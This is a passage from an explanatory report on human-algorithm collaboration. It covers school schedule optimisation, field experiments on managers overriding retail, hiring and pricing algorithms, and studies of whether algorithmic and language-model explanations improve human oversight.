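The method has two weaknesses. Officials can only tick boxes that somebody thought to include, so a new concern may still send them back to the researchers. An empty result is also easy to misread. If no schedule meets all seven conditions, the conditions may conflict, or the few thousand stored schedules may not include one that meets them all. To find out, someone has to run the algorithm again with those conditions built in, which is practical when a run takes seconds.

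### How much the comparison can show

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded from the process. Martin worked on both projects, so the account is informed but not disinterested. The two cities also differed in ways that have little to do with the software.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
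| Outside pressure | No state law on start times | State law with a 2022 deadline |
| Schools at the time | Open, with start times largely unchanged for decades | Teaching online before a reopening |
| Earliest elementary starts | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Schools with new schedules | 105 of 125 | All 133 |
| Annual savings | $12 million expected | Over $5 million |

The pandemic may have helped San Francisco a great deal. It had already disrupted families' morning routines, and Delarue calls the reopening a chance to start with a clean slate. The law also prevented officials from satisfying opponents by leaving the schedule unchanged.

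Boston had consulted people too. According to a Boston Public Schools slide deck, the district received survey responses from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff, and held 17 stakeholder meetings. In 2016 it had even postponed the change to allow more consultation. But people answer a survey like this before they know what they would have to give up to get what they want. A parent could sincerely favour later high school starts and learn only in December 2017 that they would mean a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. This is a plausible reason why Boston's consultation failed, and a tool for comparing schedules would address it, but the two cases can't confirm it.

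The difference between the two cities was also smaller than one plan against thousands. Chang spoke of "initial scenarios" that Boston had run before settling on its plan, and San Francisco's families ended up with a single schedule. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among those who used the San Francisco tools, but most other accounts describe district officials using them. If officials did most of the comparing, the case is good evidence that the tool helped the people making the decision, but weaker evidence that seeing alternatives won over the people it affected.

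The district's survey a year later doesn't settle this, because it had no comparison group whose schedule came from a single recommendation. INFORMS reports that a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student analysis of 6,304 responses, found average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, slightly better than neutral. Satisfaction seems to have depended heavily on whether families got the hours they wanted. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73 and those who got their third 1.84. Satisfaction also varied by race, from 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents to 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents, with African American respondents at 2.98, so a wide choice of schedules didn't by itself remove the kind of concern that QUEST had raised in Boston.

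Parents in the two cities may even have had opposite preferences about start times. In San Francisco, satisfaction fell by about 0.03 points for each minute a school's start moved later, while parents in Boston protested against earlier starts.

### Letting a language model run the search

In *Do Later School Start Times Help California Students?* (Sanganeria, 2026), Terra Ziporyn of the nonprofit Start Schools Later says that most schools in California had no team of researchers to build them a spreadsheet. A language model that runs the optimisation and discusses the results might be a cheaper substitute. Drossman and colleagues tested this approach on a reduced version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, 5,857 students and 59,049 possible schedules. Other language models simulated the parents, principals and administrators. Each had a hidden formula that scored every schedule,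 but had to describe its preferences in ordinary language.

Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated users got their best possible schedule 65% of the time. With only one exchange, they got it 17% of the time, even though they tried to say everything relevant at the start. This controlled comparison, which the two cities can't provide, supports the idea that people need to react to concrete proposals before a computer can find what they want. But the formulas didn't change during a conversation, so the experiment measures how well users conveyed preferences they already had. Real officials may also discover new preferences, or settle too early on the first schedule they see, as some of the pilots did with their routes.

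The researchers also compared general-purpose chatbots with versions that had instructions and tools designed for school scheduling. The tailored versions found better schedules in fewer exchanges, though the gap narrowed with newer models. The general chatbots wrote their own optimisation code and sometimes made modelling errors without any visible sign. An official could then compare several schedules carefully and still choose badly because the costs shown for them were wrong.

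## Retail and hiring managers who could override the tool

A retailer with hundreds of stores can test whether its managers improve on the software by following the managers in some stores, following the software in others and comparing the profits. San Francisco couldn't test its 2021 school hours this way, because it ran only one set of hours that year. A few retailers have made the comparison, and whether the managers helped depended on what they knew and which part of the decision they could change.

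### Parts that merchants refused to remove

Car parts are hard to stock because a car has about 30,000 of them, most of which fit no other model, and a driver whose car won't start will not wait for a back order. A US parts retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part at each store from local car registrations, weather and sales history. The tool recommended removing weak sellers, but the company's merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

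In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested whether the merchants were right. For each part, the company followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. The main analysis used the roughly 4,400 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

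The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The company put the cost of holding a part in stock at 25% of the part's own cost, and many of the parts that merchants kept didn't sell often enough to cover that holding cost.

For new products, though, the merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline. Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the difference to private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from the original manufacturers, so these suppliers see which parts are selling before the retailer has any sales history. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange this information all the time. For an old part, the sales history probably already reflects most of what a supplier could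 add.

The gain on new products is also more robust than the overall loss. It stayed significant at the 1% level when the researchers varied assumptions such as the cost of holding stock, while the overall loss was sometimes significant only at the 10% level. The tool only proposed removing parts, so the experiment didn't test parts that merchants would have liked to add.

### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

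*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, describes a later experiment at a US chain of car-parts stores. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm then made the stocking decision. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The algorithm used the merchants' adjusted forecasts for some products and ran without human intervention for the others. The adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

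Merchants changed the tool's forecasts for about four in five established products, but nearly all the benefit came from a small share of the product range.

| Products ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Share of the net gain from adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| The other seven tenths | 8.9% | −6.8% |

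By these estimates, the company would have gained about 7% more from merchants' adjustments if they had reviewed only the top 30%, and merchants would have done less than a third of the reviewing. The researchers explain the pattern by motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants have more reason to take care over products that earn a lot, can add more where there is little sales history, and can learn more from large suppliers.

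Kesavan and colleagues also work out how good an adjustment must be to improve a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2·cov(ε, η).

The adjusted forecast has a lower error variance than the algorithm's, σ²(ε), only if cov(ε, η) is below −½σ²(η). Merchants must raise forecasts that are too low and lower forecasts that are too high reliably enough to outweigh the noise their adjustments add. If a typical adjustment is half the size of a typical error, the correlation between adjustments and errors must be below −0.25. A merchant with real but weak information can therefore make the forecast worse. In the experiment, the adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of roughly 1,768.

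The gap of more than ten percentage points between the two experiments doesn't measure how much better it is to edit inputs than to override outputs. Both took place at American car-parts retailers, and Kesavan and Kushwaha had planned further experiments with the first retailer. But the 5.77% loss from overriding concerns parts that a tool had already singled out as weak, while the 4.92% gain from editing comes from a much broader range. The first experiment also compared stores and the second compared products. Neither randomly assigned merchants to edit forecasts or to overrule decisions, which would show which works better.

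There is still good reason to expect a difference. Suppose each sale of a part earns $20 and keeping the part in a store costs $50 a year, so stocking it is profitable only where yearly sales exceed 2.5. The algorithm forecasts one sale a year at each of 40 stores, two at another 40 and three at the remaining 20, so it recommends the part only for those 20. A supplier then correctly tells the merchant that demand will be 50% higher than forecast at every store.

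| What the merchant does | Stores with the part | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 20 | $800 |
| Overrides it and keeps the part in every store | 100 | $400 |
| Raises the forecast by 50% | 60 | $1,200 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a merchant can be right about demand and still lose money by overriding the algorithm. The merchant can't tell from the supplier's news at which stores the part has become profitable. Working that out store by store would mean a hundred decisions for one part, and the algorithm can make them all once it has the right forecast.

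The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that takes a forecast from managers, corrects it for bias and calculates the order from it. Across eight laboratory experiments, this method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms used for comparison.

Editing inputs helps only if the software has an input for what the manager knows. The flight-planning software, for example, had no input for how uncertain a storm forecast was. A manager who thinks the algorithm is optimizing for the wrong goal also needs to be able to change the decision itself.

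Other evidence on adjusted forecasts is less encouraging. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports on 30 million forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, where planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, partly because the planners were too optimistic. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it. These studies measured accuracy, but Kesavan and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring more profit. A merchant who improves the forecasts for a few valuable parts and worsens those for many cheap ones can still make money for the company.

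### Zara's markdown tool

Managers may also override a tool out of habit. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. One manager in each country set prices every week and had to decide hundreds of prices at the start of a sale.

Before they had the tool, managers roughly estimated when a group of products would run out by dividing the remaining stock by current weekly sales. With 600 shirts left and 50 sold a week, the shirts would run out in twelve weeks. If the date fell after the end of the sale, they cut the price. They also liked to merge price categories, because that left fewer prices to set.

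The new tool forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. For example, if a store can sell 95 of its 100 coats at €20 or 70 of them at €30, the higher price earns €2,100 instead of €1,900 but leaves 30 coats unsold. A manager used to clearing the shelves sees those unsold coats as a failure.

In 2008, a pilot of the tool in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchised stores. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so their incentives matched the tool's objective, but their departures from its recommendations followed the old rule. In Zara's own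 stores, the probability of departing from a recommendation was 2.3% higher for each extra week the stock would last and 6.8% higher for each extra price category. Franchise managers were slightly less likely to depart when they had more categories to price.

The screen probably encouraged the old habit. Its designers had modelled it on the earlier reports, so stock and run-out times were still prominent. In summer 2011, Zara added the figure the tool was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's full-price value. This had no significant effect on adherence. A manager who sees a score of 43 can't tell whether it is good. A year later, Zara also showed managers their own score for the same product group and week of the previous year's sale, for comparison. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%.

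This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. The researchers had to compare franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores, who had helped to improve the interface. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least, but fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move closer to the average next time even if nothing else changes.

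Zara wanted managers to follow the recommended prices more often, which is a different goal from giving them more control. Wanting more adherence made sense if the recommendations were usually better than the managers' own prices, as the pilot suggested, and Zara's revenue measure improved overall between 2010 and 2013. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca didn't check which departures from the recommendations were mistakes, and a manager who accepted every price without looking would have counted as a success. They note that managers who let the algorithm do the thinking "effectively remove themselves from the decision-making process".

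Parts of the design could still have improved managers' control. Last year's score let managers judge their own pricing, and when they entered a different price, the tool recalculated its revenue forecast so they could see the likely effect. The adherence figures don't measure how often managers used the recalculated forecast to test their own ideas.

### Hiring against the test

A retail manager can see in the next week's report that a shirt is selling badly, but a hiring manager may wait months to learn whether a choice was good, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Turnover was a serious problem. Among workers whose jobs had ended, the median stay was 99 days, and the first weeks of that were paid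 training.

The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but didn't require them to follow it. The firms introduced the test gradually across locations, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so it contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then used data on about 91,000 hires by 445 managers to study how managers used their discretion. When a manager hired a yellow applicant, they counted one exception for each green applicant left unhired. When a manager hired a red applicant, they counted one for each yellow or green applicant left unhired. They calculated an exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete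 for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Five green applicants are left unhired, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two yellow applicants would have made twelve, the most possible, so the exception rate is 5/12, or about 42%. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

Among managers at the same location, those who made exceptions to the test's recommendations more often hired people who left sooner, even after the analysis accounted for the applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. The result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes, though some managers may still have had useful private information.

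Among the roughly one-quarter of hires with data on output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions went with higher productivity, which might have explained why these managers gave up longer service.

The study didn't assign exceptions at random, a weakness that the car-parts experiments avoid. The data also leave out job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down, the manager who then hires a yellow one appears to have ignored the test. Managers might also make more exceptions when the green applicants are unusually weak. The researchers used several comparisons to limit these problems, but they can't rule them out as firmly as an experiment could.

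Managers may trust their own choices over a test partly because they are overconfident. In an online experiment with 754 managers by Dargnies and colleagues, 34% delegated hiring to an algorithm. The share rose to 50% when managers received feedback on how well they had hired, which many managers don't get in their actual jobs.

### What merchants know and whom they answer to

Managers with good information can still face pressure to decide badly. Choi, Forker and colleagues studied how information and pressure affected managers' decisions at a car-parts retailer, and they describe the results in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations. Of all their decisions in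 that category, they made the right one 53% of the time, overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have 38% of the time, and left it alone when they might have improved on it about 10% of the time.

About 38 of every 48 overrides, or nearly four in five, were therefore probably wrong. Taken at face value, the figures also imply that managers could hardly tell which recommendations needed changing, since they changed about half of those that did and nearly half of those that didn't.

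Managers did better where the model had less useful information. The researchers found that managers' discretion improved stocking decisions for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, which fits the gain on new products in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment. But managers were only slightly more likely to override the model in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.7% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with stable demand.

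Incentives had a much larger effect. The retailer supplies both its own stores and independent ones. According to the managers, the independent owners seem more careful with their cash and see the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. A downward override generally meant leaving out a part that the model recommended stocking. These overrides tended to make the decisions worse, because the parts would probably have sold.

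An independent owner who pays for a part that could sit on the shelf for two years may reasonably be cautious, even if the retailer would make more money by stocking it. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that the store pays for a part only once it sells. Unlike a better explanation of the forecast, this would address the owners' reason for pressing managers.

### Using overrides to improve the software

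Knowing why workers override an algorithm can also help a company decide what to change in the software. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated packing plan exactly, and moved the items to a larger box.

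The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and had the algorithm change its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this reduced the switching rate for the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and their average packing time by 4.5%. The improvement came from instructions that were easier to follow, so the workers didn't need persuading.

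This approach could go wrong if a company applied it to every kind of disagreement. Software that learned to predict Zara managers' price cuts and recommended them in advance would have excellent adherence, but it would restore the rule of thumb that the tool was meant to replace. Before using this approach, the company needs to know whether people depart from the software's recommendations because their own judgment is better.

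### The case for limiting overrides

Amazon has considered enforcing its warehouse staffing software's recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers who repeatedly overrode the software because they feared having too few workers or thought that a warehouse changes too quickly for an algorithm. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Business Insider investigation, one internal planning document listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026, and another said that Amazon couldn't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Amazon disputes the story's premise, saying that it is testing the software at a few US warehouses and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

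The argument about measurement has some merit, because if managers replace most recommendations, nobody finds out how those recommendations would have worked. Amazon had already tried something similar at one warehouse in 2019, where executives told managers to rely on the software and mostly not to intervene. A former manager there told BloombergQuint that the message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that people could learn from it. This produces information, but the warehouse suffers the effects of every error. The car-parts retailer tested its recommendations by ignoring its merchants in only 15% of the stores for each part.

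A company can also block only the overrides likely to do harm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets prices by default and category managers can override it with deeper discounts. The company ranked these overrides by comparing the profit margins it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's.

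In the first experiment, researchers blocked some of the overrides in the lower-ranked half for 15 days without telling the managers. Profit on the affected products rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because half of these products would together have lost money at the managers' prices. In a second experiment, with about 650,000 products, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products with an approved override, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the overrides in the better-ranked half reduced profit, so a total ban would have prevented the managers' mistakes but also lost their valuable knowledge.

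The overrides did harm partly because category managers always proposed the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each. A manager who correctly saw that a jacket was going out of fashion in Germany would also cut its price in countries where it was still selling well. As in the car-parts example, the manager might help more by telling the software about the trend and letting it calculate the prices. Two weeks is also a short time to judge discounts that may be meant to clear stock before the season ends.

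Zalando's managers didn't know that the company was blocking their prices, which made for a cleaner experiment. If the blocking stayed secret permanently, managers would have an override that only seemed to work. A manager whose discount fails the screen should be told and be able to explain why they chose it, because a ranking based on the company's own predictions may undervalue information that those predictions leave out. For example, the demand forecast used to score a discount may not account for the fashion trend that makes it worthwhile.

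The evidence favours limits on overrides that depend on the product. Retail managers have added the most value with new or volatile products, which have little reliable sales history, and with products valuable enough to deserve their attention. A company could send those products to a person for review, let people correct the forecast when their knowledge is about the forecast, and ask for a reason before they overrule the software on an established, low-margin part. It could also keep following the software in a small random share of stores to check whether the limits are still appropriate. That check would be much harder to justify in hiring, because it would mean choosing some people against the judgement of the manager who had met them.

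## When explanations help a manager disagree, and when they do not

The car-parts managers overrode good recommendations nearly as often as bad ones. Showing people how the software reached each recommendation might help them tell the two apart, but two field experiments give conflicting evidence. At a fashion company, staff overruled a model more often when they could understand it, and their results suffered. At a lender, staff who could see an algorithm's reasons disagreed with it about as often as those who couldn't, but were better at choosing when to disagree.

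### Tapestry's two models

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared two models meant to help allocators at Tapestry, a New York company that then owned the accessories brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. The allocators decide which products to send to each shop and how many.

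For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from an interpretable model, one that a person can follow. It took a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays, and was too complex to follow.

Allocators accepted more of the recommendations from the model whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* reports that when the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

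To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the interpretable model's recommendation surprised the allocators, they looked for the reason and often made up a story that connected the model's inputs to its output. They then overruled the model because of that story. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a recommendation because you overestimate how well you understand a complex process.

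Suppose, for example, that the model gives the latest week a weight of 50%, the week before it 30% and the one before that 20%. A shop sold 12, 6 and 5 handbags in those weeks, so the model forecasts 6 + 1.8 + 1, or 8.8, and recommends sending nine. The allocator sees that most of the forecast comes from one good week, decides that a tour group must have visited, and sends six. The story may be true, but sales of one handbag in one shop vary a lot by chance, and a person can think of a story for almost any jump. With the machine-learning model, the allocator has no single week to explain away.

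Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this reassurance combined with the difficulty of questioning the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding the workings of a single model would make people use it better. The two models also used different data. An allocator who raised the three-week average just before a holiday might have been correcting for something it left out.

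Higher acceptance helped at Tapestry because the recommendations were good. Allocators who trust a model because their colleagues vouched for it have no particular reason to stop trusting it when it makes a mistake.

### Loan officers who looked for contradictions

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested disclosure more directly. People evaluated real loan applications with an algorithm. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and the algorithm's rationale was either hidden or visible. In all four conditions, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

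The improvement came from a small number of cases, because the algorithm was already very accurate. Evaluators did best when they overruled it after noticing what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the factors behind a recommendation don't fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper's loan application and highlight three factors: a steady income, two earlier loans repaid on time and frequent phone calls at night. The first two are reasons to approve the loan. An evaluator who sees these factors can ask whether the phone calls should outweigh the repayments, which is a reason to reopen the file that the word "reject" alone would not give.

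People also disagreed with the algorithm because they made decisions differently, but that disagreement didn't improve the results. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing the rationale made overrides more selective without substantially increasing the rate of disagreement.

Too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is expected when an accurate algorithm leaves few errors to correct. But an override can succeed more easily in lending than in allocation, because a loan decision has only two possible answers. An evaluator who correctly rejects a "no" therefore knows the answer is "yes", while an allocator who correctly rejects a recommendation to send nine handbags still has to work out how many to send.

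The evaluators who worked with the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers, without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that went bad. Lu considers this important for fairness, because a wrong rejection harms someone who would have repaid. A lender trying to replicate the result will find wrong rejections hard to count, since it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

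A closely related experiment gives an idea of how large the gains can be. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a microloan company, which makes small loans. Some evaluators saw 12 standard facts about each applicant, such as income and home ownership. Others also saw about 60 more, including shopping habits, phone use and how often the applicant visited places such as shopping centres and hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports these default rates:

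| Who decided | Loans that defaulted |
|---|---|
| The company's evaluators before it introduced AI | nearly 12.8% |
| People with the larger file | 10.6% |
| The algorithm alone with the larger file | 5.2% |
| People with the larger file, the algorithm and its explanation | 3.1% |

Of every 1,000 loans granted, 31 would default, compared with 52 for the algorithm. A default rate can fall because a lender rejects more people, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the decisions were better. The two experiments also shouldn't count as fully independent evidence, because their designs are very similar and they share two researchers.

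The most useful result for a designer is that people improved on the algorithm's decisions only when they had both its explanations and the larger file. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators connected the factors in the explanation with overlooked facts and could correct the algorithm's mistakes. For example, the algorithm relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and evaluators who reconsidered its decisions tended to reduce that bias.

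This may also explain part of the difference from Tapestry. The loan evaluators could check the reasons for a decision against a detailed file on the applicant, while the allocators who invented explanations for a sales figure often had little to check them against. But borrowers may reasonably object to the larger file, since it requires the lender to track where they go and what they drink.

### Whether the forecast already includes the festival

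Sometimes the fact that should change a decision isn't in the recorded data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. It found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

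To use private information well, a manager also has to know whether the algorithm already has it. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people tend to ignore this question. Instead, people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give each the same weight every time:

final prediction = w·A + (1 − w)·M.

Here A is the algorithm's prediction, M is the person's own prediction and w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. It leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable information that it lacks, and not closely enough when they don't.

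In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Suppose a shop manager has to order sandwiches for Saturday. The algorithm forecasts sales of 240. The manager thinks an ordinary Saturday would bring 200 sales and knows that a local festival will add 100, and so predicts 300. Giving the two predictions equal weight, the manager orders 270. The table compares this order with two simpler choices, assuming that the algorithm is right about everything it takes into account.

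| | Forecast leaves out the festival | Forecast already counts the festival |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 340 | 240 |
| Manager averages and orders 270 | 70 too few | 30 too many |
| Manager adds 100 and orders 340 | Correct | 100 too many |
| Manager accepts the forecast and orders 240 | 100 too few | Correct |

Averaging is wrong in both cases. If the forecast leaves out the festival, no weighting can produce the right order of 340, because both numbers being averaged are lower than that. With equal weights, the manager includes only half of the festival's effect, which makes the order 50 sandwiches too small. The manager's guess for an ordinary Saturday was also 40 too low, and averaging keeps half of that error, which makes the order another 20 too small.

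The manager could avoid this by learning which inputs the algorithm uses. If the inputs are past sales, the day of the week and the weather, the manager should add 100. If they include a local events calendar that lists the festival, the manager should accept the forecast. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this "feature transparency". In their second experiment, it reduced prediction error by 25%, even though participants still couldn't see how the algorithm combined its inputs. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

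A list of inputs won't always show whether the forecast already accounts for the festival. If the festival took place on the same weekend last year, "past sales" may include part of its effect. The software's designers would need to say whether the forecast uses that weekend's sales. The manager may also be wrong about the size of the festival. Even if the forecast leaves the festival out, adding 100 is better than averaging only if the festival adds more than 65 sandwiches.

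The participants were also predicting demand in an online task, whereas a manager with hundreds of products may not think about the inputs for each one. Still, a list of inputs is easy to provide. It may cause less of the trouble seen at Tapestry, because it shows managers where their knowledge could help without giving them a calculation to find fault with. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of explanation.

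The software could also prompt the manager to enter what is missing from the list and how much it would change sales. It could then add 100 to the forecast automatically. This would resemble the car-parts merchants' corrections to forecasts, but with a check that the forecast doesn't already include the correction.

### Convincing reasons from a language model

A language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that researchers have warned of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing rationale for it. The article attributes the research to Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington but doesn't name the researchers.

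Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux, Charles Ayoubi, Ying Hao Chen, Pei-Hsin Wang, Camila Lin, Rebecca Spens and Pooja Wagh first presented the project under a more hopeful title, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, and described the same experiment in a 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 2026 press reports concern a newer version.

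In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations submitted to a challenge run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. One group worked without AI. Another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and a third saw the same recommendations with written reasons. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts.

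Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people working alone agreed with the model 54% of the time, while both groups that saw its recommendations agreed roughly 75% of the time. Adding written reasons therefore made little difference to the overall rate, but it made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. Evaluators who read the reasons rejected more of the submissions that the experts wanted to advance, though they also advanced fewer of those that the experts would have rejected.

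In the newer version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The conference paper reported that both groups with AI did better than people alone, and that written reasons brought no further improvement. It seems safe to conclude that the reasons didn't help, but it is less certain that they cancelled out the benefit of the recommendations.

The comparison also relies on the judgement of four experts, not on how the innovations eventually performed. An evaluator who disagreed with them about an unusual idea may have been right. This matters because Lane and colleagues worry that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

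According to the conference paper, evaluators were more likely to agree with the model when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. In the loan study, inconsistency alerted people to a mistake. A language model that writes a smooth argument for its recommendation may remove that warning without making the recommendation better. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people the raw factors for some decisions and a polished paragraph for others.

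Like the allocators at Tapestry, the evaluators thought they understood more than they did, but the effect was the opposite. The allocators rejected good advice because they could break down the interpretable model's forecast, while the evaluators accepted bad advice because the argument they received already seemed complete.

### Confidence without accuracy

Other experiments show that written reasons can help. On the law school admission questions described earlier, a language model's explanations helped people correct nearly half of the AI's errors. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and people corrected 36.2% of the errors.

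Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. They asked 27 participants to answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. A language model wrote half of the explanations, and the other half were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer.

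| | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

The researchers also gave harder puzzles to separate groups of twenty. People who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, although they rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5. Those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer corrected 37.5%. This difference could be due to chance. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

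Results may have been better on the law questions because a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the short text of the question. A verbal description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. But the researchers used ChatGPT-5 for the law questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the puzzles, so the quality of the explanations may also have differed.

### Reasons that a manager can check

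A manager can check an explanation if it makes a claim they can compare with something other than the system's own account, such as a delivery record, a file or what they know about the town. If an explanation makes the recommendation sound better but gives the manager nothing to compare, it can only persuade them. The purchasing software from the earlier example could explain its choice of firm K either way.

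| Explanation for choosing K | What the manager can check |
|---|---|
| K is a dependable partner with a strong record and competitive terms | Very little |
| K scored 90 for price and 70 for reliability, and price counts for 60% of the total | Whether those weights suit this order |
| All of K's late deliveries were in winter | The delivery dates and the plant's busiest months |
| The ranking uses price quotes and delivery records, but no news about suppliers | Whether anyone has heard something important about K |

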